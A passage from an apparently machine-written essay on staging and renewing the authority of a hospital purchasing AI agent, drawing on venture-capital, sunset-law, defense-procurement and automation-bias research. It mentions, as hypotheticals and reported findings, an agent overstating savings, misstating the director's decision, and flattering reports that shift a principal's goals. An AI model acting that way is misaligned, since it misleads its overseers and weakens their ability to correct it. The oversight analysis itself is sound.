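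The ranking may matter because it forces managers to choose between projects. *Optimizing the Stage-Gate Process*, by Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, describes leading companies that score projects at their gates because they have too many for their resources. A manager with ten projects and money for six has to refuse four. The purchasing director, reviewing one agent with a budget already set aside for it, can approve every stage without turning anything else down. The group could change that by comparing the agent's next $300,000 with another use of the money, such as hiring three buyers.

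### Money in rounds

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies that have little collateral to offer a bank. Historically, they have funded about 1% of the business plans they receive, according to Gompers and Lerner's *Short-Term America Revisited?* (2003). Even so, they cash out successfully from a fifth or fewer of the start-ups they back, according to estimates cited in Bergemann and Hege's *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning* (1997). Partly because so many start-ups fail, investors often pay in *rounds*, and founders must keep returning for more money. A small first round lets an investor try an idea that would be too risky to fund in full.

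Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked on firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market value relative to book value. An investor can sell a failed firm's machines, but half-finished research may be worth nothing to anyone else. The study compares industries, and short gaps between funding rounds can also mean that a firm reached its milestones quickly, so the results cannot be used to set a renewal interval in weeks.

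They do suggest where the hospital group should keep intervals short. If the agent buys too many gloves, the wards can still use them, but the group recovers nothing from $50,000 spent on a useless analysis of suppliers. Unrecoverable spending does more harm per hour, so the review should come earlier under the interval formula.

*The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors farther from a company use more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. Yet if distance makes each review more expensive, there should be fewer reviews under the formula. Nearby investors probably learn a lot by dropping in between rounds, while distant ones depend on the founder having to come back and explain. For the hospital group, formal renewals can therefore be further apart for work that the finance department sees in its ledger every day,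 but should be closer together for work that nobody sees, such as negotiations with suppliers.

### A small model of when to stop

Bergemann and Hege model a project that is either good or bad, though nobody knows which. A good project has a chance p of succeeding in each period that it receives money, and a bad one never succeeds. Let α be the probability that the project is good. After a funded period without success, it falls to

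α′ = α(1 − p)/(1 − αp)

If each period costs k and success is worth R, the investor should continue only while

αpR ≥ k

Suppose each quarter of funding costs $100,000, success is worth $1 million, and a good project has a 30% chance of success each quarter. The investor starts with a 50% probability, α, that the project is good. The project is worth funding as long as α is at least 33.3%. One failed quarter lowers α to 41.2% and a second lowers it to 32.9%, so the investor should stop after two failed quarters.

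This plan is worth $70,000 on average. Paying for the full year upfront, with no refund, would lose $20,000. Most of the $90,000 difference comes from not paying for further quarters once the project has succeeded. About $17,000 comes from abandoning the project after two failures, which is the same kind of option value as the right to leave the implant contract.

So far the founder has been honest, but because she controls the money, she also controls what the investor learns. If she spends the first $100,000 on herself, she knows that nobody has tried the idea and still gives it a 50% chance of being good, while the investor sees a quarter without success and lowers his estimate to 41.2%. To keep her honest, the contract has to compensate her for both the money she could have taken and the better chance of later success she would have kept. Bergemann and Hege show that this compensation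 can cost more than the project is worth, in which case funding ends too early.

The founder can also make the figures look better than they are. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) shows that an investor's option to abandon a project gives the founder a reason to do this "window dressing" to short-term results, so that the money continues. The temptation is greatest near the threshold, since at 32.9% a slight exaggeration is enough to keep the project going for another quarter. The paper's remedy is a security that the investor can convert into shares. Figures good enough to impress him may also lead him to convert, which would leave the founder with a smaller part of the company.

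*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) compares two short rounds with one long one and finds that two rounds can lead to either more or less manipulation in total. In that model, measures against fraud have more effect in the first round than in the second. The finance department should therefore check the agent's first-quarter savings most thoroughly, including whether it has moved orders from March into April.

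### Why bad projects get more money

The stopping rule assumes that an investor who learns that a project is bad will want to stop. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show why this assumption can fail even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a poor project needs two rounds of $100,000 and returns $140,000. No lender who knew this would start it. But once the lender has spent the first $100,000, a second $100,000 brings in $140,000, so he funds the second round to cut his loss from $100,000 to $60,000.

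Unlike the psychological escalation in Staw's experiment, refinancing a poor project is a sound decision at the time. The harm comes earlier, because founders who expect a second round have no reason to hold back poor projects, and the lender attracts more of them. The lender would like to promise never to refinance, but once a project needs more money, both sides gain if he breaks the promise. The economist János Kornai had described state-owned firms under socialism that ignored losses because the state would cover them, a condition known as a *soft budget constraint*. Dewatripont and Maskin regard soft budget constraints as normal and ask what could harden them.

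Their solution is to use a lender who has too little money to fund both rounds. He has to bring in a second lender, who takes part of the return and cannot see how well he has supervised the project. He therefore has less reason to supervise, and the project's value falls to, say, $90,000. Nobody will then put in another $100,000, so founders with poor projects do not apply.

The hospital group is in the position of the large lender, because it holds the whole $1.2 million. A credible threat of refusal might discourage a manager from proposing a weak project, though it would not deter the agent, which did not choose to apply. The group would be foolish to harden its budget by supervising less. Requiring more parties to agree would suit it better, since Dewatripont and Maskin mention that this makes refinancing harder to arrange.

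### What staging costs

The small lender in this model also turns away good projects that are slow to pay off. When Dewatripont and Maskin add such projects to the model, the market can settle into a state where lenders are small and capable founders choose quick, moderately profitable projects because they don't expect anyone to finance slower ones to completion.

There is some evidence of this in venture capital. Barrot compared 3,435 funds between 1980 and 2010 and found that those with more time left before they had to return their investors' money backed younger companies, whose patents then grew more. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that as early experiments became cheaper, investors gave a little money and limited supervision to more start-ups, which they were also more likely to abandon. Investors favoured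 ideas that could be shown to work quickly and cheaply, and the share of complex technologies fell.

Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimates that about 40% of US start-ups first funded between 2005 and 2015 closed when they were worth continuing, and that half of these would have gone on to a sale or a stock-market listing. He also estimates that, at any time, 12% of start-ups with money left from their last round should already have shut down. These figures come from a model, because nobody can observe how a closed company would have done. They also depend heavily on the difficulty of finding new investors for each round, which the hospital agent does not face. The agent could still lose its authority for an unrelated reason, such as a backlog in the director's queue.

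Larger up-front payments also have drawbacks. Gompers and Lerner observe that venture firms make larger initial investments during booms, which weakens the control they get from staging. They also estimate that the effect of venture money on patenting is about 15% lower in the most overheated periods. Weaker control is only one possible reason, since booms also produce many near-identical companies, such as the nine internet pet-food suppliers of the late 1990s.

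The hospital agent could develop the same bias towards quick results. A price cut appears on the next invoice, while a better system for storing surgical supplies might take a year to save anything. If the group considers only savings to date at every gate, the agent has a reason to drop the storage project. The group can accept other evidence for slow work, such as a successful trial in one hospital. It can also leave out a gate where it would learn nothing. In a model by Roth, investors do better to pay up front when the information available halfway is poor, and to wait when it is good.

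### How far the comparison holds

A start-up can spend a funding round only as fast as it can hire people and buy equipment, whereas the hospital agent could commit $300,000 in an afternoon. Dividing the budget into stages limits the total loss but does little to slow it, so the running total and other event triggers are still needed within each stage.

The director would also face many more decisions. A new product goes through four to six gates, whereas renewing thirty agents monthly would take 360 decisions a year. Experience with gates and funding rounds supports holding a few serious reviews, but it doesn't show how well anyone would perform at the three-hundredth review of the year.

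Founders own shares, draw salaries and care about their companies. Remedies such as convertible securities work through that stake, and an agent has none. It may still present its work too favourably if its training rewarded finishing tasks, as the tests on versions of o3 suggest. People around the agent, such as the manager who proposed it and the vendor who charges for its use, may have a more ordinary interest in keeping it running. Meng found that US founders with better outside opportunities receive smaller and shorter rounds, which fits the theory that investors use staging to protect themselves against founders who could walk away and demand better terms. An agent cannot make such demands, but its vendor can threaten to leave or raise the price once the hospitals depend on the agent.

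In a later funding round, a new investor may value the company independently, but no outsider bids for the hospital agent. The nearest substitute is a quote from a purchasing firm for making the same savings, which the director could at least use to check whether she is overpaying.

A founder who hopes to raise money for another company has a reason to protect their reputation. The hospital agent will not be starting another company, though its record can affect whether the group buys from the same vendor again. If all thirty agents run on the same model, that record is in one way more informative than a founder's, because a fault in one agent is a reason to look for it in the other twenty-nine.

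The hospital group's clearest advantage over investors is in inspection. In Bergemann and Hege's model, the problem arises because the investor cannot see how the founder uses the money. The group can log every action and payment, so an agent could hardly divert $100,000 unnoticed if someone compared the ledger with the plan. Such checks would justify fewer formal rounds, as better visibility seems to for investors who live near their companies.

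### A three-stage mandate for the hospital agent

The group could divide its twelve months into three stages, each with its own grant. The agent could spend $1.1 million, and the other $100,000 would stay in the wind-down reserve. All the thresholds are invented.

| | Stage 1: January to March | Stage 2: April to June | Stage 3: July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $300,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
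| Powers | Sign contracts up to $20,000 for ordinary supplies | Sign contracts up to $50,000 for ordinary supplies | Sign contracts up to $100,000, including surgical supplies |
| Results needed to open the stage | A successful test on last year's purchasing records | Lasting price cuts of 2%, confirmed by invoices | Lasting price cuts of 4%, with spare stock back at 30 days' supply |
| Other evidence needed | Names of the buyers who would take over | A rehearsed stop at one hospital | An exit cost below $100,000 |
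| Further price cuts that finance must expect | 4.6 percentage points | 3.4 percentage points | 2.1 percentage points |

The last row is based on the cost of finishing. In April the group would still need to spend $800,000. With supply spending of $24 million a year, each percentage point is worth $240,000 a year, so the group needs at least another 3.4 points to recover the $800,000 within a year.

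Monthly renewals can continue the current stage, but the next stage can be opened only at a gate. The director and the finance department would have to agree at each gate. They could open the next stage, end the project, or send it back once for up to 30 days, with no new money or powers. Without those limits, sending a project back could become a way of continuing it without a decision.

Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, examined 464 funding rounds in 290 German companies. They distinguished contracts that set milestones for later funding in advance, contracts that leave each round to new negotiation, and contracts that mix the two. The hospital group needs a mixture. It should fix the sums and criteria in January, as it does with forecasts, but it should be free to stop if it no longer wants the savings, even if the criteria are met.

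The gate at the end of March should be the strictest. Suppose the project achieves lasting price cuts of 1% by March and 1.5% by June, and is on course for only 4% by December. The table includes one year of savings and excludes exit costs.

| Date | Already spent | Cost of finishing | Further savings from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $0 | $1,100,000 | $960,000 |
| 31 March | $300,000 | $800,000 | $720,000 |
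| 30 June | $600,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |

In January and March, the remaining cost of finishing the project is more than it would bring in. By the end of June, the remaining cost is less than it would bring in, although the project is no better. Stopping in March would lose the group $60,000 overall, stopping in June would lose it $240,000, and finishing would lose it $140,000. This is the problem Dewatripont and Maskin describe, and the group avoids it only if the finance department's March forecast is realistic. If an agent forecast 6% by December, the project would look worth finishing in March too.

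If the forecast is wrong and the project reaches the June gate, it will miss the 4% criterion, but the group will save $100,000 by waiving the criterion. Enforcing it makes sense only if that prevents larger losses later, for instance by showing managers with other weak projects that the group will stick to what it wrote in January.

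## Rules that keep refusal possible

Criteria written in January will stop a weak project in June only if somebody applies them. The hospital group can make this more likely by deciding in advance who must agree to a renewal and what happens if nobody answers a renewal request. It also needs a way to check whether its reviewers are still paying attention.

### What silence should mean

If the purchasing director does not answer, the agent's authority can continue, lapse, or be reduced, for example to a safe hold. A lapse protects the group from an unreviewed agent, but it stops good agents whenever the director is busy.

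In the earlier example, the agent has a 10% chance of being off course, and renewing it for a quarter is worth $40,000 on average without a review and $90,000 with a perfect review. Suppose also that a lapse costs $20,000 in interrupted work, and that letting the agent do reduced work for a quarter gains $30,000 if it is on course and loses $50,000 if it is not.

If silence means continuation and the director reviews only 18% of requests, the average result is 0.18 × $90,000 + 0.82 × $40,000, or $49,000. The last column gives the share of requests she would have to review under each default to do equally well.

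| What silence means | Average result without a review | Share of requests she must review |
|---|---|---|
| Authority continues | $40,000 | 18% |
| Authority continues in reduced form | $22,000 | 40% |
| Authority lapses | −$20,000 | 63% |

With a fairly reliable agent, letting authorization lapse by default is worthwhile only if it gets the director to review far more requests. This default is easier to justify for a riskier agent. At a 20% chance of trouble, continuing without review loses an average of $20,000, the same as a lapse.

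For any given level of attention from the director, reducing the agent's work is better here than letting its authority lapse. But it puts less pressure on the director to answer, and a safe hold with no end date effectively lets the agent continue without an answer. A sensible compromise is to end the authority after two weeks in a safe hold.

### What happens when subscriptions stop renewing themselves

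The 18% comes from research on consumers. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) observed customers under both defaults. A subscription normally continues until the customer cancels it. But when a bank replaces a payment card, the customer typically has to enter the new details, so for a short time, doing nothing cancels the subscription. The study followed 635,021 subscriptions to ten large US services, all on cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up.

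The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. A general move to other cards does not seem to explain the increase, because purchases of groceries and gas on the new cards returned to their old level.

Einav and colleagues could not tell from the data whether customers had forgotten about their subscriptions or found cancelling too much trouble, so they estimated a separate model for each explanation. In the inattention model, customers make an active decision in only 18% of months on average, with a range of 4% to 50% across the services, and their inertia raises sellers' revenue by 87%. In the model based on the effort of cancelling, inertia raises revenue by 120%. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the first model and 48% in the second.

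These estimates hold the original subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers foresee their own inertia. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that many subscribers are inert but argues that the remedy depends on why they don't cancel.

That is true of the hospital group too. An end date helps a director who has forgotten about the agent much more than it helps one who renews because the exit cost is too high. Ending authorization by default also causes mistakes. Of the accounts that dropped a service for at least two months, about 20% later returned, and some of those customers may never have wanted to leave.

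### Emergencies and sunset laws

Governments have used lapse defaults for decades. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a US national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Presidents have renewed the November 1979 emergency over Iran more than forty times, and more than forty emergencies were in force in 2025. Many of them support sanctions that a president may have good reason to keep, so the renewals do not prove neglect. But the president holds the emergency powers and also decides whether to renew them, without needing anyone else's agreement. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019.

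State *sunset laws* give the decision to someone outside the agency under review. In Texas, most state agencies come up for review about every twelve years and close unless the legislature passes a law to keep them. A commission with its own staff studies each agency first. In several hundred reviews since the late 1970s, Texas has abolished roughly forty agencies and merged or transferred about fifty more. More often, the legislature keeps an agency and changes its powers or management.

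A deadline like this also gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses doctors, because the lieutenant governor had held back the bill to force a special session on unrelated measures. If the hospital group requires the finance director's signature, she could block the renewal of the agent that orders IV fluids to win a concession on something unrelated. A safe hold limits the harm while the two directors argue.

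### When the law presumes termination

US weapons programmes face a stricter, event-triggered rule under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), the Pentagon must notify Congress of a *significant breach* when a programme's cost per unit rises 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original one. A *critical breach* occurs at 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original.

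Since 2009, the defense secretary has had to terminate a programme after a critical breach unless he certifies five things in writing within 60 days of the date a cost report is due. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* gives the current text:

- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
- The Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new estimates reasonable.
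- The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control costs.

A December 2025 amendment removed the duty to consult the military's joint requirements council but kept the presumption of termination. If a programme survives, the U.S. Code normally requires the secretary to restructure it and rescind its latest development approval. The programme then needs a new approval before most new contracts can be signed.

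Few programmes have ended this way. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. Eighteen programmes breached more than once. GAO named only two programmes that failed to win recertification, and could not tell whether breaches had caused five other terminations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* lists 20 critical breaches from 2009 to 2015 and two terminations after the presumption became law.

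POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the mechanism is not working. The counts alone cannot show whether this is true, because the surviving programmes may have deserved to survive. The ways around the rule are better evidence that it is weak. Until Congress added the original estimate as a second standard in 2006, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by revising the estimate a programme was measured against. The change put eleven more programmes in breach. One helicopter programme reportedly cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

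Decisions also come late. Up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach and the secretary's certification, or 285 around the time of the president's budget. GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when fewer options remain. *H.R. 4372*, as introduced in July 2025, would put a 30-day limit on steps in the reporting process.

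The Sentinel nuclear missile programme shows what the presumption can and cannot do. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach, and in July the official who led the review certified the programme to continue. According to the Department of Defense, the programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the estimate of September 2020. The existing missiles were ageing, so stopping also carried risks. The Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* reports Representative John Garamendi's complaint that the review had not covered whether the country needed land-based missiles at current levels. None of the five findings requires reviewers to consider that question.

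The official did withdraw Sentinel's approval to enter full development. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) describes a programme still restructuring in February 2026. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December that a new approval was near. The rule did not stop the missile, but it took away an approval that the programme had not regained almost two and a half years later.

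The hospital group can use the fixed baseline too. It should compare the agent's projected cost with both the original January plan and the latest version, because a series of small amendments could otherwise hide a large overrun.

### Fewer reviews for low-risk research

US ethics rules for research on people now require fewer scheduled reviews than they once did. The Common Rule, which most federal agencies that fund such research follow, used to require an ethics board to review each study it oversaw at least once a year. A revision that took general effect in January 2019 dropped this requirement for most studies that qualify for a simplified initial review because they carry minimal risk, and for studies that have only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left.

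The agencies that made the revision reasoned that yearly reviews of such work gave participants little extra protection and took time away from riskier studies. A board can still require them if it records its reasons. Researchers must still get approval before changing a study, except for urgent changes to protect participants, and must report unexpected problems. The revision removed the default schedule but kept the event triggers. Because it rested largely on the agencies' judgement, it sets a precedent for reviewing less often but doesn't show that participants are equally safe.

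If the group moves twenty of its thirty agents, such as those that buy office paper and linen, from monthly to quarterly renewal, the director's yearly decisions fall from 360 to 200. At an hour each, that frees 160 hours, enough to add an hour and twenty minutes to every monthly review of the other ten. The comparison with research is imperfect, because a survey's questions are usually the same in its third year as in its first, while an agent can gain tools and suppliers. The low-risk agents therefore still need end dates, and a change in their powers should trigger an earlier review.

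### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

Asking the director to write down her reasons makes her answerable for them. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in simulated flight tasks when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But written reasons can become formulaic. The Congressional Research Service notes that Nunn-McCurdy certifications use the exact wording of the statute, though the secretary must attach an analysis. Defending a decision in writing may also strengthen a person's commitment to it, as the replication of Staw's experiment suggested. The director could instead write the best reason to refuse and the figure that would have changed her mind. The agent should not draft these for her.

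The director can also record a judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, which protects her from the anchoring that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. A first judgement can also become an anchor, so the director should write "continue", "narrow" or "end" after reading the finance department's summary, then feel free to change her answer when she reads the agent's case.

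Rotation brings in someone who has not defended the earlier decisions. The GAO figures offer weak evidence that this helps. Breaches rose in 2001 and 2009, the first years of new administrations, and the Pentagon attributed some of the 2001 breaches to new managers who adopted higher, independent cost estimates. However, missing annual reports may also have shifted when breaches appeared. Rotation can also do harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts argued that frequent turnover at the top had let the armed services wait out each reform, and that a long-serving team may have helped to reduce breaches after 2010. The hospital group could have two reviewers and replace one every six months, so that somebody always remembers the old contracts.

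A second approver helps only if both approvers check carefully. If one reviewer working alone catches 50% of problems, two equally careful and independent reviewers would catch 75%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, for twice the work. Below about 29% each, they catch less than one careful reviewer would alone. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding errors from automation bias in simulated flights. Giving each approver a different question is probably safer, as Nunn-McCurdy does when it leaves the cost estimates to a separate office. At the hospital group, finance could judge whether the savings are real while the director judges whether the group still wants them.

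### Seeded tests

Some airport X-ray machines check screeners' attention during ordinary work by inserting stored images of weapons into pictures of real bags, a method called *threat image projection*. After the screener responds or misses the weapon, the machine shows that its image was inserted. Managers get a record of misses, and screeners get more practice with targets they would otherwise almost never see.

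Laboratory work suggests that the practice can help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards, although several other remedies failed. The sessions worked by making people readier to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms. The experiment with 1,053 coding testers used a planted fault only to measure attention, so it cannot show whether repeated tests would improve attention.

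The finance department could run a seeded test on a copy of a real check-in report. It might list a delayed order as a $15,000 saving and send the report to the director with the month's renewals. If she approves it, the software records her answer but issues no grant, and finance tells her the same day that it was a test.

Such tests take time, and reviewers can learn to look only for the kind of fault that finance usually plants. The director may also dismiss a real warning as another test, so she should treat every fault as real until finance tells her otherwise. The group should use the results to improve reports and workloads. If it punishes each miss, reviewers will have a reason to warn one another about the tests.

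### How to tell whether renewal works

No single figure is enough, because each can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults caught | Whether reviewers notice known problems | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Clean test reports refused | Whether reviewers refuse good work | A reviewer who approves everything scores perfectly |
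| Problems found later that a review could have caught | Real misses | Problems that nobody finds do not count |
| Renewals that changed the goal, powers or budget | Whether reports affect decisions | Reviewers can make trivial changes |
| First judgements reversed after reading the agent's case | Whether reviewers defer to the agent | The agent may have been right |
| Requests that reached the end date unanswered | Whether reviewers have too much work | Hasty approvals also keep the number low |

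The first two belong together, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted fault. The group also needs enough tests to estimate the detection rate. If it adds 18 faulty reports to 360 renewals in a year and reviewers catch nine, the true rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 71%. One or two tests are too few to estimate the rate for a single agent with twelve renewals a year, so the group should combine results across agents.

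Changes made at renewal suggest that the decision is more than a formality. In March, the director renewed the agent's mandate but removed its access to staff rotas and told it to restore spare stock. The group can check a sample of such changes later to see whether they addressed a real problem.

A quota of refusals would be a bad measure. Suppose that 10 of 100 agents are off course and the group demands 20 refusals. A perfect reviewer has to stop ten good agents to meet the quota, which costs $1 million at $100,000 each. A reviewer who reads nothing can also meet it by refusing 20 agents at random, which on average stops 18 good agents and catches two bad ones. If 30 agents were off course, a reviewer might stop looking after the twentieth refusal.

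### What AI rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override that output or stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

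Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends training people to recognise automation bias and auditing whether their oversight works, and seeded tests could help with those audits. Article 14 would probably not cover the hospital agent. Neither it nor the Singapore framework includes a rule that an agent's authority expires unless someone renews it, so the hospital group has to write that rule into the grant.

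## Whether the same principal can catch a mistaken goal

Those rules help the purchasing director refuse to re-authorize an agent that is doing badly. They are less useful when the agent is doing exactly what the hospital group asked, but the goal itself is wrong. The person who chose the goal then has to judge it, often with the same information and values that led her to choose it.

A mandate can go wrong in three ways, and renewal is better at revealing some than others.

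| Fault | Hospital example | What a renewal can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent departs from the goal | The agent counts orders it has moved to April as savings | The fault itself, if the director has independent records |
| The goal rests on a false belief | The group chose 10% because a consultant said similar hospitals pay 10% less, but those hospitals do far less surgery | The error, if someone rechecks the reasons for the goal as well as the progress towards it |
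| The goal reflects poor values or neglects other people | A cheaper dressing sticks to the skin and hurts patients who change it at home | The pain, if complaints reach the director, but not that it should matter to her |

The patients' pain from the dressing costs the group nothing, so the finance ledger records only a saving. A director who had never thought about these patients may change her mind once she hears from them. But a more accurate report will not change the decision of a director who already knows about the pain and thinks the saving is worth it.

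### What repeated reviews miss

Suppose that 30% of mistaken goals are invisible to the director, because she lacks some piece of knowledge or does not regard the harm as a harm. Each renewal catches half of the visible ones that are still uncaught. (These figures are invented.) The share of mistaken goals that survives n renewals is

S(n) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ

One renewal leaves 65%, two leave 47.5% and three leave 38.75%. Twelve leave just over 30%, and more renewals by the same director can't bring the share below 30%. She has no chance of detecting the invisible goals, so they do harm until the mandate ends, however often she reviews it.

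A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the goal is right. If one goal in five is mistaken at the start and the director never rejects a good one, the chance that a goal is mistaken falls to 8.8% after three approvals and only to 7.0% after twelve.

A different reviewer can catch more mistaken goals. Suppose the chief nurse can see two thirds of the mistaken goals that the director cannot, and catches half of those in one review. After three renewals, a review by the nurse removes at least 10 percentage points, whereas a fourth review by the director removes 4.4. The nurse's review helps more only because the nurse knows and cares about different things. A second purchasing manager with the same training and targets as the director might see none of the 30% that the director cannot see.

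In practice, the 30% can shrink or grow. The director may learn something that reveals a problem, or she may gradually accept a result she would have rejected in January.

### Whether people notice changes in their own choices

To notice that a goal has shifted, the director has to remember what she originally chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported noticing afterwards were included. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called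 this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

It also affects moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, then secretly reversed two of the statements before asking participants to explain their ratings. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than others. Even when participants had chosen the most extreme rating on the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

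*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a similar method with AI-written text. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers, and on some trials the next page showed the other answer as their choice. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. An unnoticed swap can also affect what people say later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 68% of the answers with an unnoticed swap had moved towards the false version in a later memory questionnaire, while only 19% of the unaltered answers had changed at all.

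Other experiments suggest that people are less blind than this. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped 328 photographs that 41 people had chosen. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, or 92% including those they correctly picked out afterwards. Some had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swap was part of the experiment. Picking out a swap afterwards does not prove that someone noticed it at the time, but participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, which suggests that they often had noticed.

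People can also accept a false account of their opinions without changing the decision that matters. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) reversed 4,848 answers in an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and participants missed 55% of the reversals. The researchers then told participants that their answers put them closer to the rival candidate. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a group with unaltered answers, a difference that could be chance. An earlier Swedish study found that voting intentions did shift.

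All these experiments relied on deliberate tricks, and most involved quick choices with nothing at stake, so their detection rates probably do not apply to a director who spends an hour on a decision and signs it. They do support a simple precaution against the agent misstating her decision. In March she told the agent to restore spare stock. If its June report begins "As you asked, we have held stock at 22 days", she might accept this, or notice the error and assume she had misremembered. The software should copy her last decision and reasons directly from the signed grant, with a button beside them for "This is not what I decided".

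New information changes minds more on some subjects than on others. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, people read challenges to statements they believed. Their belief weakened by an average of 1.28 points for non-political statements but only 0.31 for political ones. About seven weeks later, it was still 0.75 points below its original level for non-political statements and 0.20 for political ones. The director's belief that similar hospitals pay 10% less is probably closer to the non-political kind, so a corrected comparison has a good chance of changing her mind. Her view of how much pain a saving can justify may be harder to change.

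### How an agent can change what its principal wants

The director may also become less likely to catch a mistaken goal over time if the agent's reports influence her, even if the agent never lies. Suppose she sees savings to the nearest dollar every month, but nobody measures how much extra time nurses spend on the new packaging. By September, she may think of good purchasing as whatever lowers the bill. If the executives have already promised $400,000 of the savings to a new scanner, questioning the 10% goal will also mean questioning the scanner.

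The best large-scale evidence on AI's influence comes from consumer chats. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on the user's values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

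The AI seldom invented facts in the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. More often, users looked for agreement, got it emphatically from the AI, and then built on its answer. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average, so the director's satisfaction with the agent's reports is poor evidence that they help her think.

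Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, and they found signs of actual distorted beliefs in only 0.048% of conversations. They could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, so the study does not show how someone's goals change over a year. Purchasing also seems closer to software than to relationships. The rate per report may be very low, but the director reads many reports from the same agent.

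Flattery may make it easier to neglect other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two studies of people who sought advice about a conflict. Compared with people who got answers without flattery, those who got flattering answers were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in one study and 10% less willing in the other. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why people were less willing to repair the conflict. A check-in report that praises the director's strategy and leaves out the patients could have a similar effect, so the group should require an entry for harm to people outside the purchasing department.

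### Whether an agent should obey a fallible person

If the director can be wrong about what she wants, perhaps the agent should sometimes refuse her orders. Researchers have built several theoretical models of when an agent designed to serve a person's preferences should defer to that person.

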